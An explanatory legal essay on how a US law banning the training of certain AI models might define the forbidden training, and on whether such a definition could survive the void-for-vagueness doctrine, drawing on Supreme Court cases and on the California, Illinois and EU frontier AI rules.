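# Defining prohibited AI training in law: fair notice and the void-for-vagueness doctrine

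## What would a law against AI training have to define?

A law against AI training forbids developers to build certain AI models. Most AI legislation instead governs how companies test, document, release or use their models. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a training ban in the US Congress. Such a law has to define the forbidden training in terms that developers can apply before they start. American courts strike down a law as void for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people subject to it fair notice of what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement by leaving officials to decide for themselves what it covers. European courts apply a related principle called legal certainty.

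Whether a definition can meet those tests depends a good deal on what happens during training and on how much developers know about a model before they make it.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model of the kind at issue is physically a very long list of numbers. California's frontier AI statute, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), calls each number a "model weight", a parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A training run is the computing job that adjusts the weights. The software feeds the model data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the size of the job in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

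Pretraining comes first and has usually taken most of the computing. The model works through a vast body of text, predicting at each point what comes next, and as its predictions improve it picks up grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, which may involve no example answers, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it gains much of the larger model's ability with far less computing.

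A ban on "training" a dangerous model, with no further definition, would leave developers guessing about what counts as training. A company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it for a week, for example, might not know whether it has trained a model or only altered someone else's. Under California's statute, the computing power used to train a model includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Distillation is not on that list, and a company that distils a model is arguably creating a new one.

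Some techniques fall outside the ordinary meaning of training. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists several ways to derive a cheaper model from a large one, including quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and pruning (deleting some of them). Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training has ended, when they answer a question. A developer can therefore sometimes change what a model does, or what it costs to run, without a training run, and drafters have to decide whether to cover that conduct too.

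Drafters also have to decide who counts as the trainer, and from what moment. The handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) warns people who draft and interpret AI laws that terms such as "developer" often matter as much as the definition of AI itself. In California, a "frontier developer" includes someone who has only started training a frontier model, if they intend to use enough computing power to exceed the statute's threshold. A company can therefore fall under the statute on the first day of a training run that will last for months.

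### What developers know, and when

Developers choose the training data, the size of the model and the scoring method, then run the training and test what the model can do. They don't write each capability into the model line by line. They usually test with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, such as chemistry problems or software bugs to fix. For dangerous abilities, testers also set longer exercises. They may ask the model to break into a simulated network, or have specialists judge whether its advice would help someone make a weapon.

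Developers can partly predict a model's abilities before a training run by extrapolating from smaller models, and they can test snapshots during the run. General performance tends to rise fairly predictably with the amount of computing used, but particular skills are harder to foresee, and a test finds only what the tester thought to look for. A better prompt or access to a web browser may bring out an ability months after release. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that some capabilities of the most advanced models may be unknowable even for a while after development. Cavello and colleagues link the problem to generality. They compare it to the step from a calculator to a general-purpose computer, since developers find it harder to forecast how people will use a system as its range of possible outputs grows.

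A law on releasing models can still work if developers discover a model's properties only after training it, because they can test the model before releasing it. Under a law on training, the developer has already done what the law forbids by the time the test results arrive.

### Compute, capability and purpose

Drafters can define prohibited training in three main ways. A compute threshold forbids training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, such as 10^26 FLOP. A capability threshold forbids models that can do certain things. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks among them. A purpose definition forbids training a model for a certain end, such as designing new pathogens.

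Tests based on computing, capability and purpose differ most in who can know whether a training run is prohibited, and when. A developer can estimate how much computing a run will use before it starts, and an outsider with access to the records can check the figure afterwards. But lawmakers care about computing only as a sign of capability, and about capability largely as a sign of risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a compute threshold as a proxy for a proxy. A capability threshold is more closely tied to risk, but developers generally cannot measure what a model can do until they have trained it. A developer knows its own purpose from the start, but everyone else has to infer it from what the company wrote down, paid for or told its staff.

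In practice, drafters combine these elements. California's definition applies a compute threshold only to a "foundation model", which the statute defines as a model that has a broad training data set, is "designed for generality of output" and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Commentators usually treat the definition as a compute threshold, and the threshold does decide most cases. But the second condition for a foundation model depends on the designer's aim, and the third on what the model can do. A chatbot above the threshold would almost certainly meet both. A very large model built only for biology might not, and its developer would have to argue over the word "designed". The outcome matters little at present, because developers covered by the definition mostly have to file paperwork with the state.

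### Definitions that trigger duties and definitions that mark crimes

A law can use the same definition either to require developers whose models meet it to file reports, write safety plans or submit to audits, or to make building such a model a crime.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and a regulation is a rule that a government agency issues, normally under a statute's authority. A civil penalty is money the government collects without a criminal conviction, often by suing, whereas a criminal penalty follows a conviction and may include prison.

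The frontier AI statutes of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union mainly use their definitions to determine when duties apply. Under the California text in AGORA, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The statute does not forbid anyone to train a frontier model of any size. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause applies only to companies above the revenue threshold, so a smaller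 frontier developer must make some of the same reports but faces no penalty under that clause if it doesn't.

Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as sharing one core template. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for large developers. Its maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). California's statute is already in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

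Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) places parts of the EU's AI Act in the same group, as duties to assess risks and disclose how the company manages them. The act also bans some things outright, such as AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. Those bans depend on what a system does to people. For the most capable general-purpose models, the act imposes duties but no ban.

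The Sanders and Casar bill would use a definition to ban a class of AI systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system in that class. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that penalties would reach 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. The sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty", the forced dissolution of the company. The idea may outlast the bill. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

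Criminal statutes usually specify scienter, the state of mind required for guilt, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Roughly, a person is reckless if they see a serious risk of doing what the law forbids and go ahead anyway. Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The objection has some force when it is uncertain which models are forbidden, because a developer who cannot tell whether a planned model will be forbidden but trains it anyway might look reckless for doing so.

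A developer who considers such a law too vague can argue in court that it is invalid in general (a facial challenge) or as applied to the developer's own conduct (an as-applied challenge).

### What a mistake costs

A company may expect a planned model to fall close to whatever line the law draws. Under a statute like California's, it may wrongly conclude that the definition covers the model and publish a report it did not owe, a burden of the sort that Maldonado calls a "compliance tax". If it makes the opposite mistake, the Attorney General may sue, but the company can publish late and keep the model. Under a criminal ban, a company that wrongly thinks its model is prohibited gives up the model and whatever good it might have done. If it wrongly thinks the model is allowed, its staff may spend years in prison, and deleting the model would not undo the offence of training it. Careful companies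 would probably stay well clear of the line, so the ban would also deter some training that its text allows.

Laws that impose duties also leave more room for correction than bans do. In the EU, training a model with more than a set amount of computing creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk, and the developer may rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That argument depends largely on tests of the finished model. An engineer charged with training a forbidden model would have to make the same argument to a jury, if the statute allowed it.

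Supporters of a ban can reply that failing to cover a dangerous model is also more serious under a ban than under a reporting law. If a reporting law misses one, the public loses some reports and some warning. If a ban misses one, and its sponsors are right about the danger, the harm could be immense; Sanders and Casar liken their prison terms to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This is a serious reason to draft broadly but a much weaker reason to draft vaguely, since a broad law can still be clear. For example, a very low compute threshold would forbid a great deal of training, and every developer would know which runs it covered.

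Cavello and colleagues observed that legislative drafters often reuse definitions wholesale, even between laws with very different goals. All three state statutes took the figure of 10^26 FLOP from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used it to determine which companies had to report to the government. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the figure. A somewhat arbitrary threshold does limited harm in a reporting requirement, but if a drafter copied it into a criminal statute, people could go to prison for crossing it.

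California's legislature anticipated part of the difficulty. Each year the state's Department of Technology must consider whether to recommend changes to the definitions. It must take into account how well a person can determine, before training a model, whether the definition applies, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are among the factors an agency weighs under a reporting statute, but if a statute made training a crime, a developer's ability to know beforehand whether it applied would bear on the law's validity.

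## When is a law void for vagueness?

The US Constitution does not mention vagueness, so courts derive the rule against vague laws from two amendments. The Fifth forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth holds state and local governments to the same standard. Even a fair trial gives a defendant little protection if nobody could have known, at the time of the act, what the crime was.

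Vagueness challenges usually fail. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), a short guide for members of Congress, describes the standard as hard to meet. Judges presume that an act of Congress is valid and do not strike it down merely because some marginal cases are hard to classify. The general formulas don't settle much alone, so it helps to see which statutes failed and why.

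### A wage that nobody could look up

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the work. Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail. General Construction was building bridges near the town of Cleveland and paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner had someone ask around, decided that the current rate was $3.60, and threatened to prosecute.

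The commissioner's survey undercut that figure. Employers near Cleveland paid between $3.00 and $4.05 a day, and General Construction's 25 labourers earned between $3.20 and $6.50. The Court held that the statute assumed a single wage where there was a range, and gave contractors no way to tell whether they owed the lowest, the highest or something in between. The word "locality" was also vague. Two people walking away from a bridge would not agree on where its locality ended, and an Oklahoma court had offered only near-synonyms such as "neighborhood" and "vicinity". A statute violates due process, the justices wrote, if reasonably intelligent people can only "guess at its meaning and differ as to its application".

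General Construction could have interviewed every employer in the county and still not known what it owed, because the legislature had never picked a number from the range. An AI developer forbidden to train an "excessively powerful" model would have the same problem, since there is no agreed quantity to measure. Estimating the FLOP in a planned training run may be hard, but the developer at least knows what to measure.

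### Notice and enforcement

The U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for the rule in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a case about a demonstration outside an Illinois high school. First, a law that doesn't give fair notice can trap the innocent. Second, a vague law risks arbitrary enforcement. Third, people who are unsure where a speech restriction ends will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to, and so give up legal speech, a point the Court repeated in a 1974 opinion.

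After explaining why vague laws are bad, the Court upheld Rockford's ordinance, which forbade people next to a school in session to wilfully make noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" the school's good order. The justices read it, in the light of earlier Illinois decisions, as covering only noise that disrupted classes or was about to, and the ordinance fixed the place and hours. A demonstrator could more or less tell by looking at the school whether the noise was prohibited, even though the ordinance's wording looks no more exact than "current rate of wages". The Court remarked that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language".

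By *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court regarded preventing arbitrary enforcement as the more important half of the doctrine. California had made it a crime for people stopped on suspicion to refuse police "credible and reliable" identification. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years, and prosecutors charged him twice and convicted him once. At oral argument the state's lawyers confirmed that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was satisfied. One officer might accept a name and address from a jogger without papers, while another might demand an account of the route. The Court struck down the statute because it let each officer set the standard, and a legislature must supply at least "minimal guidelines to govern law enforcement".

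The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a loitering ordinance under the same requirement in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999). Chicago had defined loitering as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose". Before the case reached the Court, two local trial judges had upheld the ordinance and 11 had ruled it invalid. If judges who had read the briefs could not agree, patrol officers were unlikely to apply the words evenly.

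California defended its statute in *Kolender* by pointing to an epidemic of crime. The Court accepted that the concern was weighty but held that it could not excuse a lack of clarity. Supporters of a training ban would get the same answer, even though they have a much larger danger in mind. They might do better with another passage in the opinion, where the Court noted that due process does not require "impossible standards" of clarity and that California could easily have been more precise. A government that had done its best with a subject that is hard to define could argue that its case was different.

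### Words of degree

Legislatures can't write criminal law without words like "reasonable", "substantial" and "reckless", and the Court has never required them to. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), a company's managers faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute, which the Court had already read to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade. The defendants objected that they could not know which restraints a jury would later find unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, replied that a person's fate often depends on judging a matter of degree the same way a jury later will. For example, someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on how dangerous the act was.

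A year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes ruled the other way. Kentucky's courts had read the state's antitrust laws to let manufacturers combine, provided that they charged no more than their product's real value, meaning the price it would have fetched under fair competition and in normal market conditions. But the market was not normal, partly because the manufacturers had combined. To obey the law, a company that made harvesting machines had to work out what a harvester would have sold for in a hypothetical market.

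*United States v. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) concerned a wartime food law that made it a crime to charge any "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessaries. A grocer accused of overcharging for sugar might have compared the price with the shop's costs, rivals' prices or last year's prices, and the statute gave no reason to prefer any of these comparisons. The Supreme Court held it void. In a companion case, one justice writing separately thought that a ban on conspiring to charge "excessive" prices was clear enough, because people naturally compare prices with fair market value. That reading is sensible, but having a sensible reading available did not save the price ban in *Cohen Grocery*.

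In *Connally* the U.S. Supreme Court tried to reconcile these decisions. It concluded that the statutes that survived used words with a technical meaning well known to the people they covered, used words with a settled meaning in earlier case law, or supplied "a standard of some sort" through their text or subject. For example, courts had been deciding restraint-of-trade cases for centuries, but they had no earlier decisions on what made a price for sugar unjust. The justices admitted that the exact difference between the statutes that survived and those that failed was sometimes "not easy of statement". *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the doctrine is itself unclear and that courts at best seem to know a vague law when they see one.

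Under these decisions, a word of degree is much safer when readers can check it against a body of decisions, an established trade usage or an observable event, such as a lesson having to stop. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a ban on an abortion procedure partly because Congress had defined the procedure by anatomical landmarks. No comparable reference point exists yet for "dangerous AI model". Borrowing a term from engineers would help only if engineers agreed on what it meant. The Congressional Research Service cites a drug prosecution under a statute that covered chemicals "substantially similar" to listed ones. The statute was unconstitutionally vague as applied to those defendants because scientists did not agree on whether their chemical was similar.

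### Risk in an imagined case

Between 2015 and 2019 the Court struck down three federal provisions that relied on the word "risk". Anyone drafting a law about dangerous AI models is likely to use the same word, so the Court's reasoning is worth examining closely.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned the Armed Career Criminal Act, which sets a minimum sentence of 15 years in prison for anyone who illegally possesses a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Congress named some violent felonies, such as burglary and arson, and added any other crime involving conduct that presents "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Lawyers call this catch-all the residual clause. One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the question was whether that counted as a violent felony.

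Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges had to classify a crime as the law defined it and ignore the facts of the particular offence, such as what Johnson had done with the shotgun. But people commit most crimes in both safer and more dangerous ways. So the judge had to imagine an ordinary instance of the crime, estimate how likely someone was to get hurt, and decide whether that likelihood was high enough, using the crimes named in the statute as a rough guide. The statute gave no means of deciding whether the ordinary possessor of a short-barrelled shotgun is on the way to a robbery or storing an heirloom in a cupboard, and judges had no agreed evidence to consult.

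The Court found it unclear how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime and how much risk was enough. It might have tolerated either uncertainty alone, but together they produced what the majority called "hopeless indeterminacy". The justices' record supported that description, since they had tried in four earlier cases to say what the clause meant and had not arrived at a workable test.

Many criminal laws require a jury to decide whether a defendant created a "substantial risk" or something similar, and the Court in *Johnson* said that it did not, in general, doubt that such laws were constitutional. A jury in one of those cases can consider what the defendant actually did, for example how fast a car was going and how many people were on the road. The law in *Johnson* was vague because it applied an inexact standard to an imaginary event, which is close to the fault Holmes had found in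 Kentucky's imaginary market a century before.

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the ruling to a similar clause that the government used to deport non-citizens convicted of a "crime of violence". James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, had two burglary convictions. This clause was slightly tighter, referring to a substantial risk that the offender would use physical force, and deportation is formally a civil matter. The Court still found the clause void, because judges had to imagine an ordinary burglary and rate its risk.

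In *United States v. Davis* (2019), a case about extra prison time for using a gun in a crime of violence, the government changed its argument and asked the Court to let juries consider what the defendant had actually done, an approach *Johnson* had described as generally valid. Five justices agreed that Congress could pass such a law but held that it had not done so here, because the clause referred to the nature of an offence in general. Justice Neil Gorsuch said for the majority that Congress could write something more specific and that prosecutors could meanwhile rely on specific crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court says law imposing extra prison time for ‘crime of violence’* (2019). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, found it surprising that a provision could be too vague after 33 years and tens of thousands of prosecutions. Such long use is some evidence that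 people can apply a law, but it did not persuade the majority in *Davis*.

A ban on AI training could fall on either side of this line. If a jury had to decide whether a developer's particular training run created a substantial risk of mass casualties, given what the developer knew and did, the statute would resemble those that *Johnson* left intact. If the jury had to judge the risk of a typical model of that kind, the statute would be uncomfortably close to the residual clause. Even the first version is not entirely safe, because if nobody had yet misused the model, the jury would have to imagine the harm, even though the training run was real.

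### Does one clear case save a law?

The government also argued in *Johnson* that the clause could not be vague in every application, because some crimes obviously carry a serious risk of injury. Some earlier opinions had suggested that a court could strike down a law on its face only if it was vague in all its applications. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the majority rejected this requirement, denying that the existence of "some conduct that clearly falls within the provision's grasp" can save a vague provision.

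The justices had disagreed on the same point in 1983. Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Kolender*, argued that a statute should be struck down on its face only if it was vague in all possible applications, at least where the challenger relied on vagueness alone. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in a footnote that it had sometimes invalidated criminal laws that could have had some valid applications, citing cases including *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), an abortion case. The Court struck down California's law even though a suspect who refused to give any identification at all would have broken it on any reading.

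*Johnson* therefore made facial challenges easier, but an earlier decision is still an obstacle for many challengers. The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) wanted to teach members of a Kurdish group that the US government had designated as terrorist how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute made it a crime to give such groups material support, which included "training" and "expert advice or assistance". The plaintiffs argued that those terms were vague, but the Court said that teaching people to use international law is training in the ordinary sense of the word. If a law clearly covers a challenger's own conduct, the challenger cannot claim a lack of notice or argue that the law is unclear when applied to others.

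It isn't obvious how the two decisions fit together. The Congressional Research Service calls the case law on facial challenges "not entirely clear", and courts typically start with the challenger's own conduct, except where the law touches on free speech. One way to reconcile the decisions is that the support statute was clear in ordinary cases and uncertain in marginal ones, whereas the residual clause gave judges no dependable way to tell the two apart. Another is that *Humanitarian Law Project* limits complaints about notice and leaves more room for complaints about arbitrary enforcement. One federal district court has suggested that facial challenges may be possible outside free speech cases when enforcement concerns create a high risk that a law is vague. Even then, a court hearing an as-applied challenge can reject the enforcement argument if the challenger's conduct is at the core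 of what the law bans.

The success of a vagueness challenge to a training ban therefore depends heavily on who brings it. A company that set out to build the most powerful model in the world, and told its investors so, would be a poor plaintiff against a ban on superintelligence, much worse than a university lab whose model was arguably just inside the definition.

### Narrowing a law, or striking it out

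Before striking down a federal statute as vague, a court has to look for a narrower reading that would make it clear. The best-known example is *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Prosecutors charged Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the collapsed energy company Enron, under a fraud statute that covered schemes to deprive people of someone's honest services. Read literally, the statute might apply to an employee who calls in sick to watch a ball game. But lower courts had decided honest-services cases for decades, and most involved bribes or kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that the statute covered only bribes and kickbacks. On that reading, it was not vague, and it did not cover Skilling's alleged conduct. Three justices objected that the majority had in effect written a new crime.

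A new AI statute would be harder to save in this way. In *Skilling*, the justices could extract a core from a large body of earlier decisions. A judge interpreting a new statute would have to find that core in the text, and the *Davis* majority declined to adopt a reading that would have made the statute constitutional because the text did not support it. A drafter could make the judge's job easier by listing specific prohibited conduct before any general phrase. If the statute is a state law, federal judges must accept the state courts' interpretation of it. In both *Connally* and *Kolender*, that interpretation was no clearer than the original text.

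If a court cannot read a vague provision more narrowly, it refuses to enforce that provision and normally leaves the rest of the statute in place. After *Johnson*, for instance, prosecutors could still use the named felonies to seek the longer sentence. A training ban that lost a central definition would probably have little left to enforce, but losing a catch-all at the end of a list might matter much less.

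The legislature may replace the law with a clearer one, but it cannot apply the new law to past conduct. People already in prison may have grounds to seek release or a shorter sentence, which was Kavanaugh's main practical worry in *Davis*. Years later, the Supreme Court was still deciding claims by prisoners who relied on *Davis*, in *Hewitt v. United States* (2025) and *Bowe v. United States* (2026).

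### Unclear laws and badly aimed laws

Developers would also have complaints about a training ban that sound similar to vagueness, such as overbreadth. Overbreadth is a free-speech doctrine that lets a court strike down a law for forbidding a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the law is completely clear. If Congress made it a crime to publish anything about machine learning, everyone would know what was forbidden, but the law would be invalid because it forbade so much protected speech.

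Vagueness and overbreadth often occur together, because officials can use a vague law against protected speech and nervous speakers will keep quiet. In *Kolender*, the justices called the doctrines "logically related". The Free Speech Center, a First Amendment reference site, notes that courts apply the vagueness test more strictly where speech is involved. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, someone whose own speech a law plainly forbids cannot challenge it as vague, but may be able to challenge it as overbroad because of its effect on others.

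A rule can also be clear but unwise, like a speed limit of 20 miles an hour on an empty desert highway. Many objections to compute thresholds are of this kind. Critics say that the number is arbitrary, that it catches harmless models and that it misses small dangerous ones. They may well be right, and legislators should listen to them, but none of this makes a threshold vague. Under the due process clause, courts generally ask only whether an economic regulation has a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a rough proxy for danger would probably pass. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court treated vagueness as a matter of degree, with a more lenient test for business regulation than for criminal law. Even the strictest version of that test is about whether the law is clear.

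The Supreme Court appears not to have ruled on whether any law was void for vagueness in 2025 or 2026. It came closest in *United States v. Hemani*, decided on June 18, 2026. Federal law makes it a crime, with up to 15 years in prison, for an "unlawful user" of a controlled substance to possess a gun. Ali Hemani had told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day. His brief first argued that "unlawful user" is too vague, according to an article by the law professor Joel Johnson, excerpted in Pepperdine Caruso School of Law's *Professor Joel Johnson, "A Victory for the Defendant"*. At oral argument, Justice Gorsuch complained that the government "has not been able to define what a user is". The government had at various times proposed anyone who had used a drug in the past year, anyone with a pattern of use, and habitual users.

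Gorsuch's opinion for the Court nevertheless rested on the Second Amendment, the right to bear arms, and none of the four opinions in the case ruled on vagueness. The majority assumed that the government's latest reading was correct and that the law covered anyone who regularly used any amount of any controlled substance. It then held that the prosecution failed because the historical laws the government relied on had applied to people incapacitated by alcohol, and the government had not tried to show that Hemani was anything like them. On that reasoning, the prosecution would fail even if the law were clear. Joel Johnson thinks vagueness was the justices' real concern and that they addressed it in Second Amendment terms. He may be right, but the lower courts still have to work out who counts as an unlawful user.

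## How strictly would a court judge a law on AI training?

Courts require less clarity from business regulations, such as licensing rules, than from criminal laws. A ban on AI training is hard to classify because it would regulate a business under threat of prison. Developers would also argue that training a model is a form of speech, and courts apply the strictest test to laws that restrict speech.

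### The scale in *Hoffman Estates*

The standard account of the scale comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates et al. v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982). The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Selling without a licence carried a fine of $10 to $500, and each day counted as a new offence. Flipside, a shop that sold records, novelties and smoking accessories, asked the village attorney which goods the ordinance covered. The owner cleared one section of the store on the attorney's advice, then sued instead of applying for a licence.

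The Court explained that how much vagueness the Constitution tolerates depends in part on the kind of law. Courts judge economic regulation more leniently because its subject is often narrow and because businesses, which have to plan carefully anyway, can reasonably be expected to read the relevant law first. A company may also be able to ask an official what a rule means. Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties because the consequences of unclear wording are less severe. A scienter requirement, which makes guilt depend on what a person knew or intended, can make up for some vagueness because people are less likely to break such a law by accident. However, a law that threatens constitutional rights such as free speech needs to be clearer, and the Court called this perhaps the most important factor.

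The ordinance in Flipside's case carried nominally civil penalties, but the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal". Its purpose was to discourage the use of the goods, and few shops would want to register as sellers of drug paraphernalia. The Court accepted that these features might call for a relatively strict test, but found that the ordinance passed anyway. Flipside admitted selling "roach clips", which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and the village's guidelines listed them by name. A lower court had objected that the guidelines never explained what a roach clip was. The justices replied that the term had a clear enough meaning in the trade and that Flipside could easily have learned it.

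The justices were also not very concerned about arbitrary enforcement, even though the village attorney, the village president and the police chief had given confused testimony about which items the ordinance covered. They wrote that the main question in a facial challenge to a business regulation is fair warning. Only a year later, the Court put much more emphasis on enforcement in *Kolender*, but that case involved a criminal law about people walking down the street.

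*Reforming Variable Vagueness*, a law review article by Rice, describes the scale as a series of "blunt categorizations". A training ban belongs in several of these categories at once, and the Court did not explain how to weigh a criminal penalty, which calls for more clarity, against a specialised business defendant, which calls for less.

One of the cases it cited on scienter, *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), concerned federal rules that told drivers carrying dangerous cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A truck loaded with a flammable chemical had exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about 60 people. The trucking company argued that "practicable" was too vague for a criminal law. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead, partly because the government would have to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route and chose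 the tunnel anyway, or had wilfully failed to look for one. The ruling is useful to supporters of a training ban because it involved a dangerous activity, a specialised industry and a word whose meaning is a matter of degree. But a trucking company could compare routes on a map before the driver left, while a developer often has no equivalent way to compare the dangers of two models before training them.

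### When a civil penalty is as bad as a criminal one

A legislature might seek the lenient test by punishing violations with very large fines or the forced dissolution of companies rather than prison. Whether that would work depends on how much weight judges give to the label "civil".

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya*, the government argued for a lenient test because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices said deportation is so severe that the criminal standard should apply. Justice Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, would have gone further, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis*. In a passage that the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process* reproduces in part, he wrote that civil laws now regularly impose harsher penalties than many criminal statutes do. A civil case can take away someone's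 home or professional licence, and can even lead to indefinite confinement. He saw no good reason to require a clearer law for deporting someone than for taking away a business licence that supports a family.

Gorsuch wrote only for himself on this point, so lower courts do not have to follow him. Still, his argument is hard to rebut when the penalty is dissolution. Unlike a $10,000 fine for a late report, dissolution ends the company, and its staff lose their jobs whether the statute calls the case civil or criminal. A company facing dissolution could also cite *Hoffman Estates*, where the Court did not treat the civil label on a $500 fine as decisive.

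### Placing a training ban on the scale

The government could reasonably argue for a lenient standard. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models from scratch, and they employ lawyers and plan their largest runs well in advance. If the statute created an agency that answered questions before training began, they could ask it about doubtful cases. These points would probably be enough for a court to apply a standard near the lenient end to a law like California's, which imposes reporting duties and civil fines.

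They would count for much less if the law carried prison terms of up to 20 years, as the Sanders and Casar bill does. The Court has never upheld a vague criminal law because the defendant had business experience. General Construction and Cohen Grocery presumably understood their markets at least as well as the officials who threatened or prosecuted them, and the Court still struck down both laws.

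A ban might also cover people with far fewer resources than a frontier developer, such as a graduate student who fine-tunes a downloaded model or a hobbyist who distils one. Neither would have a compliance department. If the statute applied to any "person", the argument that the regulated parties are sophisticated would be weak for many of the people it covered. In an as-applied challenge brought by the student, the judge would consider the student's situation rather than a large company's.

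A scienter requirement would help, but only to the extent that the law defined what the developer had to know. Suppose a statute punished anyone who knowingly trained a "dangerous" model. The prosecutor would have to prove knowledge, but that would not clarify what "dangerous" meant. In *Boyce*, the government had to prove that the company knew a fact, namely that a safer road was available. Requiring proof that the developer knew the planned amount of computing, or knew that the model had passed a specified test, would help in a similar way.

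A criminal training ban would therefore probably face a strict test even if nobody raised free speech. As Flipside's defeat shows, a law can pass such a test, particularly when it plainly covers the challenger's own conduct.

### Is training a form of speech?

No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers the training of an AI model. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, gives the fullest argument that it does in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit against Colorado. The complaint describes training as a long series of editorial decisions. Engineers choose which texts to include, write example answers to sample questions, and tell the people who rate a model's answers what to reward, and all of these choices are reflected in the model's weights.

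xAI gives an example from basketball. Suppose a model trained on general text associates the sport more strongly with Nikola Jokić than with Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, so its answer to who is the best player is Jokić. A developer who supports Oklahoma City could fine-tune the model on chosen examples until its answer changed to Gilgeous-Alexander. xAI argues that the developer would then have expressed an opinion through the model, much as an editor does through a newspaper.

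Older cases about computer code give this argument some support. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, and putting a program's source code (the version people write and read) on the internet could count as exporting it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that requiring a licence before publication was an unlawful restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges and never issued a new one, so the ruling is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the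 government's interest in what the code can do also counts.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order to take the program down, because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it, regardless of what it taught a reader.

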